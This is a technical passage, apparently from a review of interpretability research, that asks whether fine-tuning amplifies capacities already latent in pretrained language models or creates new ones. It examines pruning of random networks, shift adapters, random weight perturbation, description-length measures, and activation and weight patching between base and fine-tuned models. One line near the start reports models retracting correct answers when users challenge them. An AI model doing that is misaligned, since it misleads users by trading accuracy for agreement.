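- Swapping the value vectors should have moved less than 30%, but moved 33% to 38% in Tulu.
- The readers' attention to the hinted letter did not rise significantly in Tulu on the published hints.

Together, these failures count against a simple account in which training only strengthens a few reader heads. Three of the other five failures concern behaviour alone. In one, very strong hints left almost no room for a further increase, and the other two were predictions about reasoning and about commercial models. A fourth concerns models that retract a right answer when a user challenges it. Patching the heads reversed 44% of these retractions in Llama, short of the required 50%.

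The remaining failure comes from the base models. In plain text, Gupta and colleagues scaled attention to the hint in the same middle layers from zero to four times its normal strength. In the Llama base model, the hint's effect on the wrong option's probability rose at every step, from 0.05 to 0.23. In OLMo, it rose from 0.02 to 0.34 but fell to 0.32 at the last step, which failed the requirement that it rise throughout. The dip is small, and even before fine-tuning, these layers influenced how strongly both models followed hints.

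## How small a change must be for a capacity to count as already there

Two hundred assistant examples made the Llama base model follow hints in chat format. We can infer that so little training revealed the mechanism rather than built it only if we limit how much change counts as revealing. Any network can be turned into any other with the same architecture by adding the difference between their weights. Without a limit, every network would therefore already have every capacity that its architecture allows.

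Nobody defends a standard that loose, but some limits that look strict prove nearly as loose when researchers test them on untrained networks.

### What random weights contain

Even a change that only deletes weights, and so seems unable to add anything, can involve training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, filled image-recognition networks with random weights and left those weights untrained. Their algorithm trains only a score for each weight, keeping the 30% of weights in each layer with the highest scores and setting the rest to zero.

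In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, the 20.6 million that were kept classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A smaller network, ResNet-34, gets the same score with 21.8 million trained weights, and training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. The 73.3% came from random weights that had one fixed size in each layer and differed only in sign, while normally distributed weights gave 68.0%.

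The intuition is that a wide network has a vast number of subnetworks, S. If each has some tiny chance q of being close enough to a good trained network, then

chance that no subnetwork works ≈ (1 − q)^S

which goes to zero as the network gets wider.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved a version for finite networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The target can be any such network of depth l and width n, as long as no layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector and no single weight exceeds 1/√(number of inputs to its layer). Its input x has d numbers and a length of at most 1. The random network has depth 2l, and each of its weights is uniform between −1 and 1. If its width is a large enough polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ it is possible to delete some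 of its weights so that

|pruned network(x) − target network(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed x

The pruned network keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor. To imitate one target weight, Malach and colleagues look for a random path through a hidden neuron whose two weights multiply to nearly that value. They need two such paths, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, because a ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative. A random candidate works with probability of order ε/d, so a layer much wider than d/ε will almost certainly contain one that works.

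Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. If a random attention layer has H heads, input dimension d, and a key and value dimension of order d log(Hd^{3/2}), then with high probability it contains an approximation of any attention layer with the same input dimension. They extended this result to transformers without normalisation layers.

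All of this depends on being able to delete single weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues prove that deleting whole neurons is only as powerful as training the output weights on top of random neurons, a method that can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron. Circuit searches usually delete heads, layers or the edges between them, so they are much less able to create a behaviour that wasn't already there.

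### Training only the inputs, or only the biases

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, kept all the inner layers of a two-layer transformer at their random initial values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores. In one task, the model must find a marker earlier in the prompt and return the value listed after it, much like looking up an object in a box. The table gives median accuracy over ten random starts.

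| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value after a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking that parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the wide random transformer can already do these tasks and that training only has to find a suitable encoding. By that reasoning, a lookup circuit would be "pre-existing" in a network that had seen no data. But the trained encoding contained a good part of the algorithm. When they trained only the final matrix, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%, which is chance. The trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained models do. Random layers were also poor at storing facts. At width 128, a model with random layers memorised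 4.5% of its arbitrary key-value pairs, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%.

Changing only a network's biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, can be enough to give it a new capacity. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer, training the biases and leaving the weights random and fixed. They prove that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, any error ε and any failure probability δ, a wide enough ReLU network of this kind can, with suitable biases, approximate the function within ε with probability 1 − δ. The proof uses biases to switch off every neuron that doesn't help, and it requires enormous widths. In practice, 32,000 neurons with a single set of random weights matched a fully trained network on most of seven image-classification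 tasks, using different biases for each task.

Given these results, a sensible control is to apply the same change to an untrained network of the same size. If that network then does the task equally well, success with the base model is no evidence that pretraining produced the capacity.

### One constant vector per layer

The most developed proposal for a limit comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They argue that a model already has a capacity if shifting its activations in the same direction for every input is enough to bring it out. They borrow the term "potentiality" from Aristotle and use it to mean an ability that is present but unused, like a grammarian's knowledge of grammar while he is silent.

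They started from ordinary LoRA adapters and measured how much the change in activations varies between inputs:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = shared part + input-specific part

The shared part is the average change in activations over all inputs, so it is a single vector at each layer. The input-specific part is what remains of an input's change after subtracting the shared part. If one input's activations change by (3, 1) and another's by (3, −1), the shared part is (3, 0), and it accounts for 9/10 of the average squared length of the changes. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the shared part accounted for 83% of the average squared length, and the cosine between a single input's change and the shared part averaged 0.91.

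That cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. An untrained LoRA with random weights reached a cosine of 0.84 with its own shared part, presumably because activations for different inputs are already similar.

The interventions are better evidence. If z is the vector entering a matrix that LoRA modifies, and μ is the average of z, then LoRA adds

BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant BAμ at every matrix, 85% of the accuracy gain remained. When they removed the constant and kept the rest, 61% remained, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The constant is therefore sufficient for most of the gain on these tasks, but most of the gain also remains without it.

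They then trained a constant directly. Their shift adapter adds one learned vector after each layer,

h′ = h + b

with the same b for every input and every token. Later layers can still react differently to different inputs, but their unchanged weights determine how. In Qwen2.5-1.5B this means training 43,008 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. Most of the 18 starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so the last column, for the three that had not, is closer to the question about base models.

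| Method | Accuracy, all 18 models | Accuracy, 3 pretrained-only models |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.620 | 0.592 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.707 |

The match with LoRA is remarkable for so few parameters, but these tasks hardly benefit from the extra flexibility that a shift adapter lacks, since raising the LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its accuracy by only 0.003. All the tasks have a fixed set of answers, and two that involve sorting articles by topic account for about a third of the total gain. A model whose score on sorting encyclopedia entries rises from 51% to 98% with a constant shift could probably already distinguish the topics and had to learn how to label them.

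### Forty-two writing systems

A constant shift is a useful criterion only if it sometimes fails. To see when it fails, Gröger and colleagues trained adapters for published intermediate checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B. They trained the adapters to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai and Bengali, using 160 questions and the finished instruct model's answers. A writing system counts if it appears in most of 40 new answers. The ranges cover three runs.

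| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Only the shared part of that LoRA | 0 | 37–40 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0 | 0 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the capacity formed between the two checkpoints, and that at 9 billion tokens LoRA was adding something the model lacked. The second row supports this conclusion because it makes it less likely that a good constant existed and training failed to find it.

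The earlier model may have had some of these capacities in a form that no single vector brings out. In two of the three runs, putting two examples in the prompt, which changes no weights, produced more writing systems at 9 billion tokens than the shift adapter did. The examples give the model text to imitate, so they may supply part of the ability. But if success with a suitable prompt proves that a capacity was already there, then the constant shift can miss some capacities.

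The test is also lenient, because it checks the script and rejects very short or repetitive answers but doesn't check whether the Thai makes sense. This may explain why LoRA succeeds so early. After just 2.1 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA got Pythia-12B to write in 39 or 40 of 40 writing systems, while the shift adapter and the prompt got it to write in none. If a LoRA trained on 160 answers can get a barely trained network to write in nearly any script, its success is weak evidence of what pretraining had put there. The shift adapter does much better on this version of the untrained-network control, since it fails when the network has had so little pretraining.

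### A cipher that no model could have known

The hardest case for the criterion is content that cannot have been in the model. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on a cipher that substitutes the first letter of the input, and on a lookup table that assigns words by an arbitrary rule. On new prompts, the adapters were exactly right 80% of the time for the cipher and 86% for the table. With larger tables, they answered 99 of 100 entries correctly, 216 of 300, and 115 of 500. Success with a constant vector therefore doesn't prove that a capacity was already there, because somebody made up these tables after pretraining.

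The reply is to separate actualised capacities, where the constant works on inputs never seen in training, from memorised ones, where it works only on the items seen. An adapter trained on 8 of the table's 26 letters answered 28% of new prompts beginning with those letters and 0.1% of prompts beginning with the other 18. For the cipher, the figures were 69% and zero. By contrast, for behaviours such as answering in French or as a pirate, 8 training examples gave the adapter 59% of the gain it got from 80, measured entirely on questions it had not trained on.

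Gröger and colleagues also separated lookup from the entries being looked up. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to get a general lookup vector, then trained a second vector to hold the entries of one new table. With only the general vector, the models invented an entry 98% of the time. With only the second vector, they wrote ordinary text, and with both, they returned entries from the table. This is good evidence that the models could already use a table and that training supplied its contents.

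But the distinction depends on what counts as a new input. The prompts behind the 86% were also new, and only their first letters were familiar. The problem is plainer in another experiment, in which Gröger and colleagues gave four models lists of 1 to 12 invented words and used a random table to assign one of three answers to each list length. The shift adapters got 93% or more right on lists of words that had not appeared in training.

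Under the definition, that is an actualised capacity, but no model can have held the random table. One can reply that the items are the twelve lengths, all of which had appeared in training, but a researcher must already know the rule to describe the items that way.

The models did encode the length of the list. A linear probe on the unadapted models could recover the right answer for every rule that a shift adapter learned. For the number of letters or vowels modulo three, both the probe and the adapter stayed near chance (33%), while a rank-64 LoRA got 52% and 55% on vowels in two of the models. So the constant shift does exclude rules that need a new computation on the input. Learning a rule this way shows that the model encodes the relevant information and that a constant shift can connect it to an answer, which is latent capacity and well short of an active mechanism.

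### Improvements by chance

A different approach is to make the change blind. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add random noise to all of a model's weights and count how often it helps. If s is the score on a task and m the required improvement, the density of solutions around the weights θ is

density(m) = probability that s(θ + noise) ≥ s(θ) + m

The noise contains no information about the task, so a high density would mean that good solutions are common near the pretrained weights. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, density rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola also turned this into a training method. It draws up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and takes a majority vote among their answers. The method scored near zero on untrained networks at every size, so it passes the control that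 pruning and trained embeddings fail.

A higher score does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of one model's gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, came from answers that the original model had got right but written in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, 2026) reproduced the gains, then got most of them without changing the weights. They added a fixed random bias to each copy's output logits, making some tokens slightly more likely, and selected and voted as before. On a set of harder maths problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise at the same budget. Ordinary random sampling with a majority vote did about as well as weight noise on strong models,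 but worse on weaker ones.

This undermines the idea that the gains reveal specialists hidden in nearby weights, although Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure there. If anything, it supports the idea that the capacity was already present, because a completely frozen network did all the computing. That capacity is a tendency to reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one over many attempts, even where the model's default attempt fails.

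Density also misses capacities that a trained constant can elicit. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random perturbations for each of nine behaviours, including the cipher and the lookup table. In 10 of 18 models, no perturbation reliably helped with any of the nine behaviours, and for three behaviours no perturbation reliably helped in any model. A trained shift adapter produced all nine to some degree.

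### Counting the information

The limits so far restrict the form of a change. Measuring how much information a change contains lets us compare changes of very different forms. The table gives rough upper bounds on that information, allowing 16 bits for each trained number.

| Change | What training chooses | Most information it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.2 million numbers | 147 million bits |
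| Pruning a random Wide ResNet-50 | which 30% of 69 million weights to keep | 61 million bits |
| Shift adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43,008 numbers | 690,000 bits |
| 100 parameters picked at random | 100 numbers | 1,600 bits |
| Best of 5,000 random perturbations | one of 5,000 | 12 bits |

Pruning belongs near the top of the table, which explains how it can get so much capability out of random weights. The fourth row comes from *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), which reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. It is hard to see how 1,600 bits could specify a skill such as multi-step reasoning, so in such cases most of the skill must have been in the model already.

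Training usually stores far less than these ceilings. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure what it does store. The model predicts each training example before learning from it, and its loss is the number of bits needed to correct the prediction. The excess description length (EDL) of n examples is

EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − n × (final model's average loss on new examples)

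Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and begins by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question. The EDL is 10 bits if the model answers perfectly after 10 questions, and 600 bits if it needs 600. Accuracy before training can't distinguish these two cases, because the model starts at chance in both. If the answers are coin tosses, the loss is still one bit per question after training, and the EDL is zero because there was nothing general to learn. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to language models and finds that a few bits from a single example can often produce much of a model's best performance when the capability was already there.

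Donoway and colleagues make explicit that EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. With a badly chosen learning rate, the same model would need more examples, so it would appear to have had less of the capacity before fine-tuning. A low EDL also doesn't prove that nothing new was learned, so the measure is better for estimating how much was missing than for deciding whether anything was. The random table that assigns one of three answers to each of twelve list lengths contains at most 12 × log₂3, or about 19 bits. Any threshold high enough to allow for a little elicitation would count that table as already there, even if the model learned it during fine-tuning.

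EDL is also hard to apply to the case studies of the amplification claim, because it compares training examples with new examples of the same kind. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic and got better at finding objects in boxes, and the 200 assistant examples used to train the Llama model contained no hints. EDL would therefore measure what these models learned about arithmetic and about answering as an assistant, not how much they had to learn to do the tasks whose circuits the researchers studied.

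## What patching between the two models can show

To find where in the network fine-tuning made the difference, researchers build hybrids by running one model with a part taken from the other. Counting how much a model had to learn doesn't reveal the location.

### Copying activations across

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step of the box circuit had improved. Ordinary activation patching usually runs one model on two prompts. The cross-model version runs two models on one prompt:

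1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and save the outputs of the chosen components.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same components with the saved ones. Everything downstream of them is still the base model's own computation.
3. Repeat over many prompts and measure the change in performance.

If the score is accuracy, the result can be expressed as

share restored = (patched base model − base model) / (fine-tuned model − base model)

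"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" copied head outputs from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Copying the Value Fetchers, which attend to the right object and write it to the output, raised Llama-7B's performance from 66% to 82%, about the same as the arithmetic models. Copying the Position Transmitters, which pass the Value Fetchers the position of that object, gave a smaller but substantial gain.

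The patch could easily have failed to help Llama-7B, because arithmetic training might have made the Value Fetchers write the answer in a form that only retrained later layers could use. Its success shows that the improvement doesn't depend on any change after the Value Fetchers, but it is weaker evidence that the old circuit itself improved.

### What the answer-fetching heads deliver

Most of the heads behind this result were not among the old circuit's Value Fetchers, the heads that fetch the answer. The patched heads came from the larger circuits found in the arithmetic models, each of which has 68 Value Fetchers. Only 27 of those are also Value Fetchers in Llama-7B. For Goat, the patch covered the 56 that most clearly carried the object, so at least 29 were new. For FLoat, it covered 60, of which at least 33 were new. Patching only the 27 shared heads would have been a better test of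 whether the old ones improved. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the gain comes partly from added heads and partly from better use of shared ones.

Even patching the shared heads would leave a second problem, because Value Fetchers come at the end of the computation. A head's output depends on its own weights, on the position signal that determines where it attends, and on what earlier layers have stored at the object's token. Training could have improved any of these, and the output would reflect the improvement whichever one it was. In the extreme case, copying Goat's entire residual stream after the last layer would transfer nearly all of its answers, whatever training had changed.

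The gain from the Position Transmitters is somewhat more informative, because Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers had to use the copied signal. They evidently could, which suggests that a poor position signal caused part of the base model's difficulty. But at least 9 of the 15 Position Transmitters copied from Goat were also new to that group.

### A three-part example

Suppose a network is a chain of three components, A, B and C. A detects a signal x, B passes it on unchanged, and C multiplies it by 3. The network gives the right answer if C's output is above 1. Fine-tuning changes only the weight in A, from 0.2 to 1.

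For x = 1, the base model computes 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in sequence and gets the answer wrong, while the fine-tuned model computes 1, 1 and 3 and gets it right. The table shows C's final output in the base model after copying one thing from the fine-tuned model.

| Component | Copy its activation | Copy its weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 |

Copying C's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the full improvement, even though training didn't change C. Copying the base model's activation of A, B or C into the fine-tuned model lowers the output to 0.6 in every case, so this direction doesn't distinguish them either. Only copying weights identifies A as the source of the improvement. B and C are carriers, components whose output contains the improvement because something upstream produced it.

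Something similar happens in real models. Laubrock copied the negated statement's activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base model. The share of the improvement they transferred peaked at layer 12, then fell to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20 onward. The share transferred by the tokens after the statement rose from 37% at layer 12 to 97% at layer 16, but the final token alone transferred most of the improvement only from layer 20 onward. A researcher who had patched only layer 20 would have located the improvement at the final token, although it was detectable in the statement eight layers earlier.

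### Reading a signal is easier than producing it

A successful patch shows that the receiving model can use a signal, though that model may have been unable to produce the signal itself. The clearest evidence comes from facts that could not have been in the base model's training data. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented films and their casts. They then ran each pretrained model using the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens. Given a headline naming one actor, the model had to supply the co-star.

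In some cases, using fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name was enough to put the right co-star among the model's top five guesses. Every later token ran on pretrained weights, so the pretrained network could retrieve a fact it had not learned in pretraining, once the name's activations contained it. With fine-tuned weights at both the first actor's name and the last token, the models performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned ones. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy was near zero.

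The same distinction holds when the signal is text. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave addition problems to three successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and swapped their written reasoning between them. All three were more accurate with reasoning written by the final checkpoint, which had undergone reinforcement learning, than with reasoning written by the earlier two. Given the same reasoning, the checkpoints did about equally well, so the earlier two could follow better reasoning than they wrote.

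If the base model can use a signal patched in from the fine-tuned model, that is evidence that the base model already had the later part of the circuit. It doesn't show that the base model had the earlier part, even in a weak form, so it isn't enough to establish that fine-tuning amplified an existing circuit.

### Copying weights instead

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the source directly. They replace one component's weights in the base model with the fine-tuned ones, then run the hybrid model on the same prompt. For an MLP neuron, they copy all its incoming and outgoing weights. For an attention head, they copy only the query and output weights, because several heads often share key and value weights.

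They tested this on instruction following, such as writing a reply entirely in capital letters. Success at such a task depends on a whole reply, so they needed an internal measure. They ran the fine-tuned model with and without the instruction and took the average difference in activations at one layer and token. If F is the similarity between a model's activation there and this direction, the restoration score of component c is the average over prompts of

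score(c) = [F(base with c's fine-tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

A score of 1 means that one component's weights close the whole gap, and a score of 0 means that they close none of it. In the three-part example, with C's output as F, A would score 1 and the others 0.

Testing every neuron this way is slow, so Sun and colleagues also use a first-order approximation. It estimates the numerator from the slope of F in the base model:

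F(patched) − F(base) ≈ sum over c's weights of (change in the weight) × (slope of F with respect to that weight)

Calculating the slopes once gives an estimate for every component. The next table compares the highest-ranked components under the two methods, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Exact test of neurons | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
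| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The approximation is useful for choosing candidates, but in the largest model it misses about half of the top neurons, so a claim about any particular neuron needs the exact test.

### Source, routing and execution

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with cross-model activation patching on the same measure. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads did severe damage, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

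From this they infer three stages. Early neurons are candidate sources of the signal that an instruction is in force. Middle heads gather that signal and route it to where the reply is produced, and later neurons act on it by changing which words come next. To check the link between the first two stages, they traced which neurons supplied the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. On average, 34% to 37% of the traced neurons, depending on the model, were among those that weight patching had found. For the best-matching head, the overlap was 54% to 57%.

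That is probably far more overlap than chance would produce in models with so many neurons, but the check is not very independent because the tracing method also multiplies weight changes by slopes, so neurons with large weight changes can rank high on both lists. The boundary between routing and execution is also partly a matter of definition, since "upstream" and "downstream" mean before and after the layer where F is measured.

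A larger concern is that the method patches all of a neuron's weights but only some of a head's. If fine-tuning altered a head's value weights, and so changed what the head copies, the test would miss the change. This choice may account for some of the contrast between neurons as sources and heads as routers. Gupta and colleagues made the same choice when they tested the hint-following heads.

Sun and colleagues also selected favourable tasks, keeping the six where steering along the instruction direction worked well and excluding those where it was too weak. To check the effect on behaviour, they copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models, which recovered a substantial part of the ability to follow the instructions. Components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

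A high score means that changes to a source neuron's weights help produce the signal. The neuron may have produced a weak version of that signal before training or done something unrelated, so the score doesn't show that the neuron is new. Ranking neurons by their outgoing weights alone reproduced the full ranking much less well than ranking them by either set of incoming weights. Training therefore seems to have mattered more for when these neurons activate than for what they write. Some of them may write the same output as before in response to new triggers, but comparing the prompts that activate each neuron before and after training would test this more directly.

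### Changes that work only together

When a component's weights are copied from the fine-tuned model into the base model, the component still receives inputs computed by the base model. If the new weights respond to something that only the fine-tuned model's earlier layers produce, that input will be missing.

Suppose the behaviour has strength u × v, where u is a weight in an early component and v is a weight in a late one. Both are 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. Copying either weight alone into the base model gives a strength of 0, while copying both gives 1. The first-order approximation also fails, because the slope with respect to each weight equals the other weight, which is 0 in the base model. Every individual score is therefore zero, even though training created the behaviour by changing exactly these two weights. Copying sets of components can reveal such cases,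 but a search that starts from individual scores may never reach the right set.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures how far late changes depend on early ones. The method splits both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers. At the first point where the two models would choose different next words, Y is the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Then

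effect on base state = Y(base lower, tuned upper) − Y(base lower, base upper)

effect on tuned state = Y(tuned lower, tuned upper) − Y(tuned lower, base upper)

dependence = effect on tuned state − effect on base state

In the u × v example, the two effects are 0 and 1, so the dependence is 1. The results for real models varied widely.

| Fine-tuned model | Effect on base state | Effect on tuned state | Dependence |
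|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its upper layers have their full effect on a state that the base model computed, as expected if the base model's lower layers already supplied everything the changed upper layers needed. In the instruction-tuned models, the upper layers lose more than two thirds of their effect without the lower layers trained alongside them. A study that patched only the upper layers of the fine-tuned model would find a large effect in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

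Zhou also varied the training prompts while keeping the target responses the same. Some models learned to answer in a format such as JSON when asked in ordinary language, and others learned to do so when given a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Dependence was higher with the codes in all six paired runs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible explanation is that the base model already recognised a request for JSON, while the code required new processing in the early layers. But dependence was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes, so a low value doesn't prove that the early layers learned nothing new.

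### Direction and hybrids

As in ordinary patching, copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model tests sufficiency, and copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model tests necessity. The two tests can disagree simply because of limits in the measurement. Laubrock notes that the fine-tuned Apertus already had the maximum measurable score on negated statements, so slight damage from the base model's activations would not show.

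Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a different kind of asymmetry. They took a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and copied its activations into a run on a false one about Seattle. Within each model, they mapped where this pushed the answer towards "true". The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Yet activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned one, while those copied the other way often failed.

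They conclude that the old representations still work after fine-tuning and that training also developed new ones. The first conclusion is well supported. But the failures could also have occurred because the same information had moved to a direction the base model doesn't read. Matching maps could not have revealed such a move, because each map compares a model only with itself.

Some hybrids behave like neither parent. Base Apertus with only its first layer taken from the fine-tuned version had a d′ of 0.73 on the textbook summaries, higher than either parent. On this task, 10 of Laubrock's 36 hybrids scored reliably above or below both parents, compared with 1 of 28 on factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. The factual judgments were also far from chance, where small disturbances matter less, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. An improvement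 after patching could still be a side effect of mixing two networks.

The table lists what each intervention can show if the hybrid is otherwise well behaved. "Tuned → base" means copying from the fine-tuned model into the base model, which succeeds if the base model gains the behaviour. Copying in the other direction succeeds if the fine-tuned model loses it.

| What is copied | Direction | Success shows | Failure can mean |
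|---|---|---|---|
| A component's activation | Tuned → base | The base model can use this signal; the source may be anywhere upstream | The signal is not enough, or the base model can't read it |
| A component's activation | Base → tuned | The tuned model needs something that the old signal lacks | The old signal is good enough, or other components compensate |
| Attention pattern | Tuned → base | Reading from different tokens is enough, with the base model's own values | What the head copies, or how later layers use it, also had to change |
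| Attention pattern | Base → tuned | The tuned model needs the new pattern | The old pattern is good enough, or other heads compensate |
| A component's weights | Tuned → base | These weight changes are enough on inputs the base model computes | The source is elsewhere, or the changes work only with others |
| A component's weights | Base → tuned | The tuned model needs these weight changes | They are unnecessary, or other changes do the same work |
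| All lower layers | Tuned → base | The base model's upper layers can finish the task | The upper layers also had to change |
| All lower layers | Base → tuned | The tuned upper layers need changes made below them | The changes in the upper layers are enough by themselves |

Some interventions fall between these rows. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) takes the keys and values that one model stores for the prompt and copies them into the other model, which attends to them as it writes the reply. This changes both where the heads read and what they copy. Laubrock cites evidence that such swaps transfer fine-tuned behaviour mainly through the system prompt and chat-format markers.

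The box patches of Prakash and colleagues belong in the first row. Copying the weights of the 27 shared Value Fetchers from Goat into Llama-7B would test whether fine-tuning improved those existing heads. If accuracy rose well above 66%, the heads would be a source of the gain. If it didn't, they might only pass on an improvement made elsewhere, or their new weights might need the better position signal that Goat computes earlier. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs along with the weights could help distinguish these two possibilities.

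## The assumption that both models use the same internal directions

A base model can use an activation from its fine-tuned version only if both models represent the same information in the same direction. Suppose Goat's heads write "third in the list" in one direction, while Llama-7B's later heads read it from another. A patch from Goat into Llama-7B would fail, even if both models looked up objects in the same way. Cross-model patching therefore assumes that both models use the same directions, and a patching score alone can't show whether they do.

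### Why the assumption is plausible

Two networks that start from different random weights have no reason to share a basis. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate everything in a model's residual stream and still get the same outputs, as long as the weights that write to the stream and read from it rotate too. If h is the vector in the stream, w is the direction that some component reads, and R is a rotation, then

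(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

Which of these equivalent versions training arrives at depends on where it starts.

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its features start out in the same directions. Rotating the whole residual stream wouldn't reduce the training error, so training is unlikely to do it. Fine-tuning also usually makes only a small change to the weights, and a rank-8 LoRA can change a matrix's output in only eight directions. Residual connections should help keep the directions stable, because components that training leaves unchanged still write to the stream in their old directions. Several later components may also read the same feature, and all of them would have to adjust if its direction changed.

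Some evidence suggests that the base and fine-tuned models use the same internal directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning leaves lower-layer representations largely intact and that some directions keep their causal effect. The backtracking study is also consistent with the assumption, since a vector from the base model could steer the distilled one. But the two models can share directions for some features and not for others.

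### A feature that rotates by 60 degrees

Suppose only two dimensions matter. The base model writes a signal of strength s in the direction (1, 0), and a later component reads the same direction, so it receives s. Fine-tuning then rotates both the writing and the reading direction by 60 degrees, to about (0.5, 0.87). The later component still receives s, and the mechanism hasn't changed.

A researcher now copies the signal from the fine-tuned model into the base model, where the later component still reads (1, 0):

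s(0.5, 0.87) · (1, 0) = 0.5s

After a rotation of 60 degrees, only half the signal lies along the direction the base model uses for it. For a rotation by an angle θ the share is cos θ, so at 90 degrees it would be zero. The other component of the vector, 0.87s, lies along a direction that the base model may use for something else, which it could disrupt.

The problem is worse if fine-tuning has also doubled the signal. The patch then delivers 2s × 0.5 = s, which the base model already had, so the patch would show no improvement even though this would be a pure case of amplification.

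In the backtracking study, the vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees. If rotation between the models accounted for the whole angle, a direct patch would lose about a quarter of the signal, but some of the angle may come from noise in estimating the vectors.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Patching can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to credit the base model with an active mechanism when it has only a latent capacity. Suppose the base model writes only along (1, 0), but one of its later components would promote the right answer if it received a signal along (0, 1). Nothing activates that component on this task. If fine-tuning teaches an earlier head to write along (0, 1), copying that head's output into the base model will produce the right answer. The base model can use the signal, but its own mechanism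 played no part in the result.

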